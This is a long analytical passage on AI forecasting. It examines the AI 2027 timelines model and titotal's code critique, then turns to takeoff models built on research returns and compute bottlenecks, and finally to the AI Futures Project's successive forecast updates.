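At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's 1.5 months is 250 hours, which is 1,000 times the starting horizon, or ten doublings. Lifland's ten years is 20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings. The table leaves out AI's help with research and the adjustments for cost and release dates.

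| Horizon required | Doublings | Wait, constant doubling time | Wait, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

The disagreement between the two forecasters moves the predicted date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight if doubling times shrink. With shrinking doubling times, even the whole of Lifland's 80% range, from one month to 1,200 years, moves the date by only 13 months. The date hardly depends on this number, which nobody knows, because the curve assumes that long tasks are easy to add once AI can do fairly long ones. This insensitivity therefore doesn't show that the forecast is robust. On this curve, for example, AI would go from thousand-year tasks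 to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks.

The date now depends on the 10% instead:

| Each doubling shorter by | Longest possible wait | Wait for 1.5 months | Wait for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 45 months | 73 months |
| 5% | 90 months | 36 months | 51 months |
| 10% | 45 months | 29 months | 37 months |
| 15% | 30 months | 24 months | 28 months |

For a ten-year requirement, going from 5% to 15% moves the date by 23 months, three times as much as the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic. But the simulation drew the required horizon at random from a very wide range and held the 10% fixed in every run that used this curve. titotal called this crazy, and the criticism is fair, because a sensitivity analysis that never varies an input can't show how much the result depends on it.

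Lifland later said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the original figure was crude and that he chose it because it "seems roughly reasonable". He arrived at the 45% weight by giving the two curves similar weight, because he thought growth should probably be superexponential but knew of little empirical support for this, and other people disagreed. That is a reasonable way to handle a disagreement, but it means the weight is based on opinions about the curve and not on measurements of it.

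### What titotal found in the code

titotal, a computational physicist, read the roughly 300 lines of code and compared them with the write-up. Some of the findings came up earlier, in the discussion of how modellers choose curves: the peak of the forecast hardly moved when somebody cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the program implied that AI had slowed research down in 2022, although the authors thought it had helped.

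In the nanosecond test, the lower start adds 36 doublings. These take more than 13 extra years in a run with constant doubling times, before any help from AI, but only eight extra months in a run with shrinking doubling times and Lifland's requirement. So the early peak stayed in 2026 while the median moved to 2035. Almost all the early dates came from runs whose shrinking doubling times ruled out a late date. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, defended much of the forecast but agreed that the test had exposed a fault. He thought the acceleration should begin only once AI can do tasks that take people at least a few minutes.

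The problem with 2022 arose because AI 2027 chose the multiplier for AI's help with research only for the present and for the Superhuman Coder, and the equation connecting the two also determined past values. titotal calculated that, to get 1.1 in 2025 and no speed-up in 2022, the multiplier for a Superhuman Coder would have to be only 1.17, instead of the 5.5 or 8.5 that AI 2027 chose.

In the gaps method, the code used the forecasters' hand-set dates for RE-Bench and contained no fit to the scores. Lifland said a fit had informed those dates, but Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the fit's 80% range. The method also restarted the time-horizon trend from the RE-Bench date with new guesses, including a doubling time of about three months. This happened in every run, so the doubling time dropped from 4.5 months to about three even in the runs with "constant" doubling times.

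The best-known graph did not come from the model either. It appeared on the *AI 2027* website, and two of the authors shared versions of it when new AI systems came out. In its caption, each doubling of the horizon was described as 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough idea. The authors later found that their code had also mistakenly made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the horizon itself.

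Publishing the code made this scrutiny possible, but finding the problems still required close examination. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier trial of the same code in which the user set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it seemed suspicious, but did not notice most of the other problems.

### The case for shrinking doubling times

Lifland and Jurkovic gave four reasons to expect superexponential growth, but one of them implies slower growth than release dates suggest. They noted that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, reportedly after seven months for GPT-4 and one month for Grok 3. Suppose two models come out a year apart and the later one has four times the horizon, so the doubling time looks like six months. If the company finished the earlier model seven months before its release and the later one a month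 before, it finished them 18 months apart, and the doubling time was really nine months. titotal made this objection, and Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument.

Another reason given for faster-than-exponential growth was the recent speed-up in METR's data. METR had suggested that companies were now training models to act as agents. titotal replied that such training might have moved AI to a faster but steady pace, or might have given a one-off boost that would soon run out. The authors now agree that the data provide little evidence about the shape of the curve. Using the speed-up as evidence also risks double counting if AI's help with research caused some of it, because the model already includes that help separately.

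AI 2027 relies mostly on an argument about skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes a lot of new specialised knowledge, while going from a thousand years to two thousand mostly takes better planning, better division of the work and more reliable correction of mistakes. Those skills help with every long task, and many times within each one, so the later doublings should need less progress. Zvi agrees, and adds that a person who can keep up an effort for a year has solved most of the problems of keeping it up for ten. The remaining problems are largely that people age and change their priorities, which AI doesn't.

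titotal doubts that this is true even of people. An amateur with tutorials can do many week-long jobs, but a year-long job usually needs somebody with years of experience. Language models also learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Neither side has a measurement, and even if the authors are right about the direction, their argument doesn't produce the figure of 10%. That figure implies that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes about 40% less progress than going from one day to two days. (titotal wrote 60%, which is roughly the share that remains.) When Lifland later worked from his own estimates of difficulty and gave some weight to past data, he settled on about 8%, so the original guess at least agrees with his more careful judgement.

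The last argument is that growth must be faster than exponential at some point if developers ever build an AI that can do everything human experts can do, at a given success rate. METR's paper on time horizons pointed out that such an AI would have an infinite horizon by definition, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. AI 2027 put this argument in a footnote in April 2025 but expressed doubt about it, because METR scores AI on how often it succeeds, not on whether it beats people. titotal noticed that this was the only argument for a curve that reaches infinity, and that AI 2027 had declined to endorse it.

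By December the AI Futures Project did endorse it. Its full reply describes a programmer who works 100 times faster than normal and can therefore make 100 attempts in the time allowed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the programmer can recognise a success, at least one attempt will succeed 87% of the time. That would hold for tasks of any length. However, the calculation assumes the attempts are independent. A programmer who fails because they lack a crucial idea will probably fail for the same reason on most of the other 99.

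Knowing that the horizon eventually becomes infinite would also help little in forecasting the next few years, as the authors accept. AI's success rate currently falls steeply as tasks get longer. Lifland has suggested that this slope should flatten if AI is gaining general skill at long tasks, but he told AXRP in August 2026 that this was perhaps not happening yet. METR can check the slope with every new model, so it is a more useful test than further argument about whether the horizon becomes infinite.

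### What the authors conceded

The project paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, another critic, whose comments had prompted Lifland to revise the model in May 2025. It accepted that the code for AI's help with research had a bug, that the RE-Bench section had little point and stayed in mainly because of a deadline, and that the graph should have shown a real run of the model. It apologised for the graph but thought titotal had exaggerated its importance, because the curve ran above the model's central path for 2025, so a new result that matched the graph would have looked even more impressive next to the model itself. That is true, but it also means readers spent months comparing new systems with the wrong curve.

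The corrections moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method as follows:

| Correction | Change in the median |
|---|---|
| Research gets harder as algorithms improve | 13 months later |
| Superexponential growth may begin later | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about the 10% | 1 month later |
| Larger starting share for software | 1 month earlier |
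| All changes of May 2025 together | 18 months later |
| Repair of the bug that titotal found | 9 months later |

Altogether the median went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. (The separate effects don't add up exactly, because each comes from its own set of random runs.)

The biggest correction, which was unrelated to the 10%, concerned how much faster research improves algorithms. The April model assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research, algorithms improve twice as fast from then on. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. In Lifland's extreme example, even an AI that could speed up today's research a million-fold would achieve very little if algorithms were already close to their limit.

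Using a range around the 10% barely moved the median because the range extended both above and below that figure. Such a range mainly affects the spread of forecast dates, which matters a great deal to anyone planning for an early or late date.

The revised model also changes when the acceleration starts. It starts immediately in a quarter of the runs and at some longer horizon in most of the others. titotal found the delayed start baffling, since the recent speed-up in the data can't be a reason to assume an acceleration that hasn't begun. The authors reply that planning skills matter more in long tasks, so their argument for acceleration is stronger there. The delay does follow from that argument, but it makes the assumption harder to test before the acceleration starts.

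As of May 2025, the two revised methods put the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25–40%. With the built-in acceleration switched off and everything else unchanged, the chance was much lower but still above 10%. Someone who rejects the acceleration but accepts the rest of the model could therefore still consider 2027 a serious possibility.

### Why model what nobody has measured?

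titotal's deeper objection is that people were making life decisions on the strength of the forecast. As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a good record against existing data before anyone relies on it, and thinks this one has neither. titotal's advice is to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland replies that people can't avoid having a view. Law school, for example, requires a large investment now for benefits over a whole career, so it is a worse choice if AI transforms the economy before the student graduates. Ignoring AI because it is speculative amounts to assuming it is far away. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't help much on its own either, because it could mean an equal chance of that happening in each of the next thousand years, or it could mean taking seriously the AI researchers who expect it within a few years, and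 these lead to different choices. Lifland also thinks readers can criticise an explicit number more easily than a hidden adjustment for whatever the model leaves out.

The events of 2025 largely support him on that last point, since titotal and Johnson could find the mistakes only because the assumptions were written down. That is a reason to publish a model, but it doesn't show how far to trust the date. titotal was right that the original presentation gave readers too little help in judging that. In December 2025 the authors added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

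Forecasters can also make a model of this kind fit almost any view. In an AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data with a curve that becomes infinite in 2045, and whether that would be just as legitimate. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on how to extend.

### How much of the date came from the data

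A rough rebuild of the model with Lifland's central inputs separates the acceleration built into the curve from the acceleration due to AI's help with research. It starts in April 2025 and includes the adjustments for cost and release dates, but leaves out the model's later slowdown in investment and hiring.

| AI's help with research | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
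| None | August 2031 | July 2028 |
| As in the published code | July 2028 | December 2026 |
| After the bug fix | May 2029 | May 2027 |

The published median of August 2027 lies between the two dates in the middle row, as expected for a mixture of the two curves. Without the shrinking doubling times, the median would have been about a year later, and without either kind of acceleration, about four years later. AI's help with research therefore moved the date more than the disputed curve did. The same was true of the gaps method, where titotal found that removing this help delayed Lifland's median by four years. Fixing the bug made the choice of curve matter more, because it increased the difference between the two columns from 19 months to 24.

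METR's data supplied the starting horizon and two candidate doubling times. With no acceleration of either kind, these give dates from May 2028 (a doubling time of 3.5 months and Jurkovic's requirement) to December 2034 (7 months and Lifland's). Even this range depends on two guesses about what a Superhuman Coder needs. Judgements about the two kinds of acceleration brought the central forecast into 2027. The judgement about how much AI speeds up research is the less weak of the two, because researchers can observe the effect on their own work and measure it better over time, whereas nobody has so far found a way to measure the 10%.

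The date in the scenario didn't come from the model. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027, and METR didn't publish its trend until March 2025. By then, moving the scenario to another year would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland says the timelines supplement mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The modelling did affect his own view, though. His median for broadly superhuman AI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 after METR's results and his work on the simple model.

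A Superhuman Coder may still arrive in 2027. If it does, the April 2025 model, which had a bug in its code and made no allowance for research getting harder, will have come closer than the corrected version, whose median was November 2029. But most of the credit for the date should go to the judgement Kokotajlo had formed before the model existed.

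## Takeoff models: research returns and compute bottlenecks

AI 2027's timelines forecast ended at the point when AI could do all of a laboratory's coding. Takeoff models cover what happens next, as AI does research that improves AI, and the improved AI does more research. But ideas get harder to find, so progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger. Researchers have tried to estimate which is stronger from the record of past AI research.

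### Returns to research

Most takeoff models borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this version:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, which most studies measure by how little computation an AI needs to reach a given level of performance. E is research labour, human or artificial. λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if some of them duplicate each other's work. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Kwa's model. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

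Once AI does all the research, software that needs half the computation lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E doubles whenever A doubles. Suppose λ is 1. If r is 2, the next doubling of A takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers share it, so it takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work, so even with twice as many researchers it takes twice as long. The table gives the length of each doubling in months, starting with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use.

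| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | Time for all ten (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 65 | 20 years |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 20 months |

With r fixed at 1.5, the equation gives infinite progress after 22 months. In reality, r must eventually fall below 1 because software can't improve beyond physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

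The most direct estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compared growth in published papers with growth in software efficiency. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, while the ranges for the other two fields both included values below 1, one as low as 0.38. Ho and Whitfill also used growth in OpenAI's staff and computation instead of papers, and the growth rates they list give an r of about 0.96.

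Chan and colleagues averaged the three paper-based estimates, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, so r determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly.

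The data could also bias estimates of r in either direction. Laboratories' computation grew very fast in the years these estimates cover, so some gains credited to better software may have come from more computation, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Papers in one field are also a poor measure of the effort behind its progress, which can depend on work in other fields. For example, language models use a technique inspired by work in computer vision.

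### When researchers need computation

An AI researcher who has an idea usually has to test it, and the test needs computation. If a laboratory suddenly has a million times as many researchers but the same chips, most of them may end up waiting for experiments. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity equation:

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is research effort, K is computation for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight on computation. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the equation becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). Enough labour can make up for scarce computation if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the amount of computation limits research effort however much labour is added.

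For the next table, K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight. Computation then stays fixed while labour grows.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.87 | 6.8 times | 102 times |
| 0.83 | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses the fourth row and puts its ceiling at about 30. The ceiling is very sensitive to both numbers in the equation. For example, giving computation two thirds of the weight lowers it from 32 to 7.6.

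A shortage of computation can stop the acceleration even when there is no ceiling. In the Cobb-Douglas case, doubling the labour raises research effort by less than a factor of two, so the condition for ever faster doublings is no longer r > 1 but

r × labour's share > 1

If companies spend efficiently, labour's share is the fraction of the research budget that goes to researchers rather than computation. Ho and Whitfill estimate this share at about a third, so r would have to be above 3. All their central estimates of r are below that threshold.

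This matters for the 17-month calculation, in which Chan and colleagues deliberately ignored computation. They define r as the return to labour alone, but Ho and Whitfill intended their paper counts to represent labour and computation together. If λ in the calculation falls to a third of 1.40, each doubling takes 46% more time than the last instead of 24% less.

Chan and colleagues note that better software might ease the shortage by reducing the computation experiments need or by letting researchers learn more from small ones, but they call the evidence on computation mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software that runs more AI researchers from software that lets AI take over tasks only humans could do, a distinction not captured by r. But it leaves the need for experiments to future research, so it doesn't establish whether a shortage of computation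 would stop the acceleration.

### Four models and the inputs that decide them

Davidson's 2023 model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. According to the AI Futures Project, the model forecasts takeoff using the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of those tasks and one that can do all of them. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a 100-fold gap takes 1.8 years to cross and a 10,000-fold gap takes 3.6, before any acceleration from AI's own research. Davidson had to estimate the gap by judgment because AI had automated hardly any research by 2023. The newer growth rates Crox put into the model changed its forecast date but don't measure the gap.

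*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model, uses the same gap and adds the wider economy. Automation raises output, which pays for more chips, which allow more automation. Its takeoff therefore also depends on how much companies invest and how much it costs them to expand quickly. Including the economy matters if computation is the bottleneck, because the economy can supply more computation, though building chip factories and data centres takes years. Both models keep running after AI has automated all AI research, but the AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims their model handles that period well.

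Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied that period in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They held computation fixed and asked how far software improvements alone could go, so r determines their result. Forethought, Davidson's organisation, had already argued from past data in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden based r on how quickly the computation needed for a given performance had fallen, then raised it to allow for AI also becoming more capable. The trend is measured, but the size of the increase rests on a judgement about how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth.

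The takeoff part of the AI Futures Model avoids that conversion by modelling research taste, on the expectation that faster coding will help less and less once experiments have to wait for computation, whereas better taste gets more out of each experiment. It therefore includes a calculation of what would happen after full automation if only taste improved. In the median case, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027's takeoff model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

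Three inputs determine these figures: how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a typical researcher does, how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The rate at which taste improves explains most of the difference from AI 2027. The authors estimated it from how fast AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. That is a reasonable starting point, but research taste may improve more slowly than skills that are easier to test. Of the inputs the authors considered plausible, 38% lead to acceleration, so different assumptions about taste could change that share a lot.

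The full model also includes coding automation and growing computation, so its takeoffs are faster than the calculation for taste alone suggests. With Lifland's inputs, it gives a 43% chance that superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, arrives within three years of an Automated Coder. He used his own judgement to raise this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and the rest of the economy. He raised the chance of a takeoff within one year only from 26% to 30%. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the question of how to model takeoff mattered more than better evidence about any one parameter.

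The AI Futures Model sets ρ at −0.15 (the 0.87 row in the table above), but its authors also consider Cobb-Douglas plausible. According to Kwa's note for METR, Lifland rejected Cobb-Douglas as the central choice because it implies that a lab with infinite compute and a fixed number of researchers would make infinite progress. Kwa found this less implausible and used Cobb-Douglas in his simpler model. He expects the ratio of labour to compute to change only 10- to 100-fold before AI does nearly all the research, so the choice has little effect on the date he forecasts. It would matter much more in a takeoff where labour grew a million-fold.

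### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. σ is the percentage change in computation per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, so these companies should have increased their computation per employee much more if computation can easily replace researchers than if it can't.

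The first estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggested that labour and computation were good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, which had grown enormously, and the estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The equation doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

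The two estimates disagree because a unit of computation became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computation. In the first estimate, they were switching to a cheaper input, but in the second they kept paying for something as its price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, yet the adjustment moved it from 2.58 to about zero. But the data for the second version are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. It also makes research computation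 cancel out of the second calculation, so the estimate of −0.10 depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices and training computation.

The ratio may also be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define research differently. A constant error would not bias the estimates, because the statistical method absorbs it, but a ratio that changed over the decade could bias both.

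Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, one per company per year, but the years they list for each company add up to only 25. They say all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but calculating computing prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Taken literally, 0.89 makes labour and computation complements instead of substitutes, though it is too close to 1 to tell. Using only data from 2020 onward gave 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which doesn't settle the question either.

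A σ of 0.89 puts a ceiling on research effort that a σ of 1 does not, but with equal weights that ceiling is more than 300 times the starting level. Near 0.89, labour's share of the budget has more influence on whether progress accelerates than the exact σ does. A σ close to zero would be a much more serious obstacle, because even a huge AI workforce could hardly speed up research without more chips.

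The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive and lists no other estimate of this kind.

### What laboratories could measure

Even if readers ignore the forecast dates, they can learn from these models which facts about AI research would make takeoff fast or slow. Many of those facts can be measured, but existing estimates are too uncertain to show which kind of takeoff to expect.

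Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more computation or human researchers. They used Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. With a return to research of 1, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold speed-up from AI, which is probably an overestimate. That speed-up works out to about 9% a point over the 16 points of progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would have had to be more than ninefold to reach 15% a point.

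The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty about r. If r, the return to research, were 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 10%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. METR's November 2026 estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic came out after this calculation.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report computation's share of their research spending, which is one of the most useful missing numbers. It rates this as highly feasible because companies already track the costs for budgets and taxes. In the Cobb-Douglas case, that share determines how much to reduce the estimates of r. The share doesn't determine σ, though, because companies with the same share today could respond very differently to a sudden abundance of labour.

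A company could measure σ directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change, though. With equal weights on labour and compute, twice the researchers would raise research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58, by 41% if it is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times the researchers would multiply effort by 4.6, 3.2 and 1.8 respectively, so asking about a tenfold increase would be more likely to distinguish between these values of σ.

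## Updating a model when evidence arrives

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025 and has updated its forecasts three times since, giving reasons each time, so readers can trace what changed the forecast dates.

| Update | Main reason for the change | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Corrected modelling | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
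| August 2026 | Coding uplift and revenue added | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | 2027, for a harder milestone | 2027, for a harder milestone |

The first three rows are for the Automated Coder and the last is for the Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and none of his co-authors expected it sooner.

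### Later in December, earlier in April

The December 2025 model put the Superhuman Coder in 2032, while the AI 2027 model had put it in 2027 or 2028. The AI Futures Project says the dates differ mostly because, in the new equations, AI speeds up research much less in the years before it can do all the coding.

The new date felt too late to Kokotajlo. AI had come so far in five years that he could hardly believe the Automated Coder was more than five years away. He had some reason to trust his intuition, because he had relied on it almost entirely for an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which had held up well. He still decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

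Lifland again chose a later date than the model's. When the old model gave December 2028 for the Superhuman Coder, his own median was 2030. In December 2025 he was glad he had chosen the later date, because 2030 now looked closer to the truth. But neither date had arrived, so the only support for his choice so far came from the new model.

Three months later both men moved their dates earlier again. METR had revised its tests, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on the faster recent trend. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5, according to the AI Futures Project. Both figures were still longer than the roughly 3.5 months that *METR Time Horizons* gives for recent models. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three working years to one.

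The toy model gives a rough idea of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Here it starts from an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, which is a fifth of the 12-hour 50% horizon that impressed Cotra in early 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon required | Doublings to go | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 working years | 11.3 | 62 months |
| 4 months | 3 working years | 11.3 | 45 months |
| 4 months | 1 working year | 9.7 | 39 months |

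The change in doubling time accounts for 17 of the 23 months. The change in the requirement, which he based on his impressions of one model, accounts for the other six. His actual median moved by only about a year and a half, partly because doubling times shrink in his version of the full model. Lifland's median moved by about as much even though he didn't change his requirement, so the April update was mostly a response to measurement.

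The authors also gave a little weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies kept predicting that research would soon be automated. They reasoned that if nobody at those companies had expected this by 2029, they would have had good reason to doubt an early date, so the predictions had to be at least some evidence for one.

### Three routes to the Automated Coder

By August, Lifland and colleagues wanted an alternative to the time horizon because forecasters disagree so much about the horizon required and the shape of the trend. They added two ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, one based on coding uplift and one on the revenue of the leading AI company.

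In the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo's inputs gave a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. If uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months instead of every 5, the same 4.25 doublings take 15 months, and the wait ends in November 2027.

The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. Uplift minus one therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of just under two months each. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend.

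Staff probably exaggerate their gains, but exaggerating by a constant factor wouldn't affect the doubling time. If everyone always reported twice the true gain, the true gain would still have grown twelvefold. The differences between the surveys are a bigger problem. The first figure is a median for staff chosen because they used Anthropic's coding agent the most, and the second is a geometric mean. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and people's difficulty in giving calibrated estimates of their own speed-up.

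For the revenue method, the authors observed that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, and guessed how much the leading company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Capabilities were rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold revenue growth each year, but the authors expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold. At those rates, a tenfold error in the guessed revenue moves the forecast date by 14 to 17 months.

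All three methods gave nearly the same date. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "struck" by this, because he had only guessed the parameters and had not done the arithmetic in his head. The agreement made him somewhat more confident, and he narrowed his forecast slightly.

The three methods are much less independent than they look. Each one sets only the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. All three share the rest of the model, including the growth of computation and the effect of AI on research, so if chip supplies stall, all three dates will be too early. The same people also chose the inputs, a few months after publishing a forecast of mid-2028 or mid-2030. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's result before he set his own uplift numbers.

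Suppose each of the three methods has a typical error of two years. Their average has a typical error of 1.2 years if the errors are independent, but 1.8 years if the errors have a correlation of 0.7. Methods with correlated errors also tend to agree whether they are right or wrong, so their agreement is no evidence about the errors they share. Kokotajlo's small adjustment was about the right size.

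The August update also corrected the outdated assumption that AI was not yet speeding up research. As this became less true, earlier versions of the model underestimated how much effective compute each observed gain in the time horizon required, and their forecast dates were too early.

### How fast the world is moving through AI 2027

Kokotajlo had another check, because the *AI 2027* scenario gives many figures for each stage of its story. Comparing them with events gives an estimate of how fast reality is moving through the scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to 75% in July after more data came in, and the August update gives 70–90%.

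Individual measures differed widely from the average. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph on the website. Uplift was far behind the scenario, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

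The overall grade therefore depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they averaged over categories of prediction. Over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figures. By August they had also dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which removed the poor SWE-bench result from the grade.

In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication in April 2025. Dividing those 21 months by the pace of progress relative to the scenario gives a new date. At 90% of the scenario's pace, it would take 23 months and happen in March 2027. At 75%, it would happen in August 2027, and at 60%, in March 2028. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder one month earlier to account for this.

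The division assumes that the pace stays the same. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computation and staff to slow. When they used the AI Futures Model to allow for this, the projected start of the takeoff moved from late 2027 to mid-2028. The check therefore still needed the model, so the two aren't fully separate sources of evidence.

### An acceleration with a probability below 4%

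From August to October 2026, a small METR team with access to internal data spent eleven weeks studying AI's effect on research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which also covers unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

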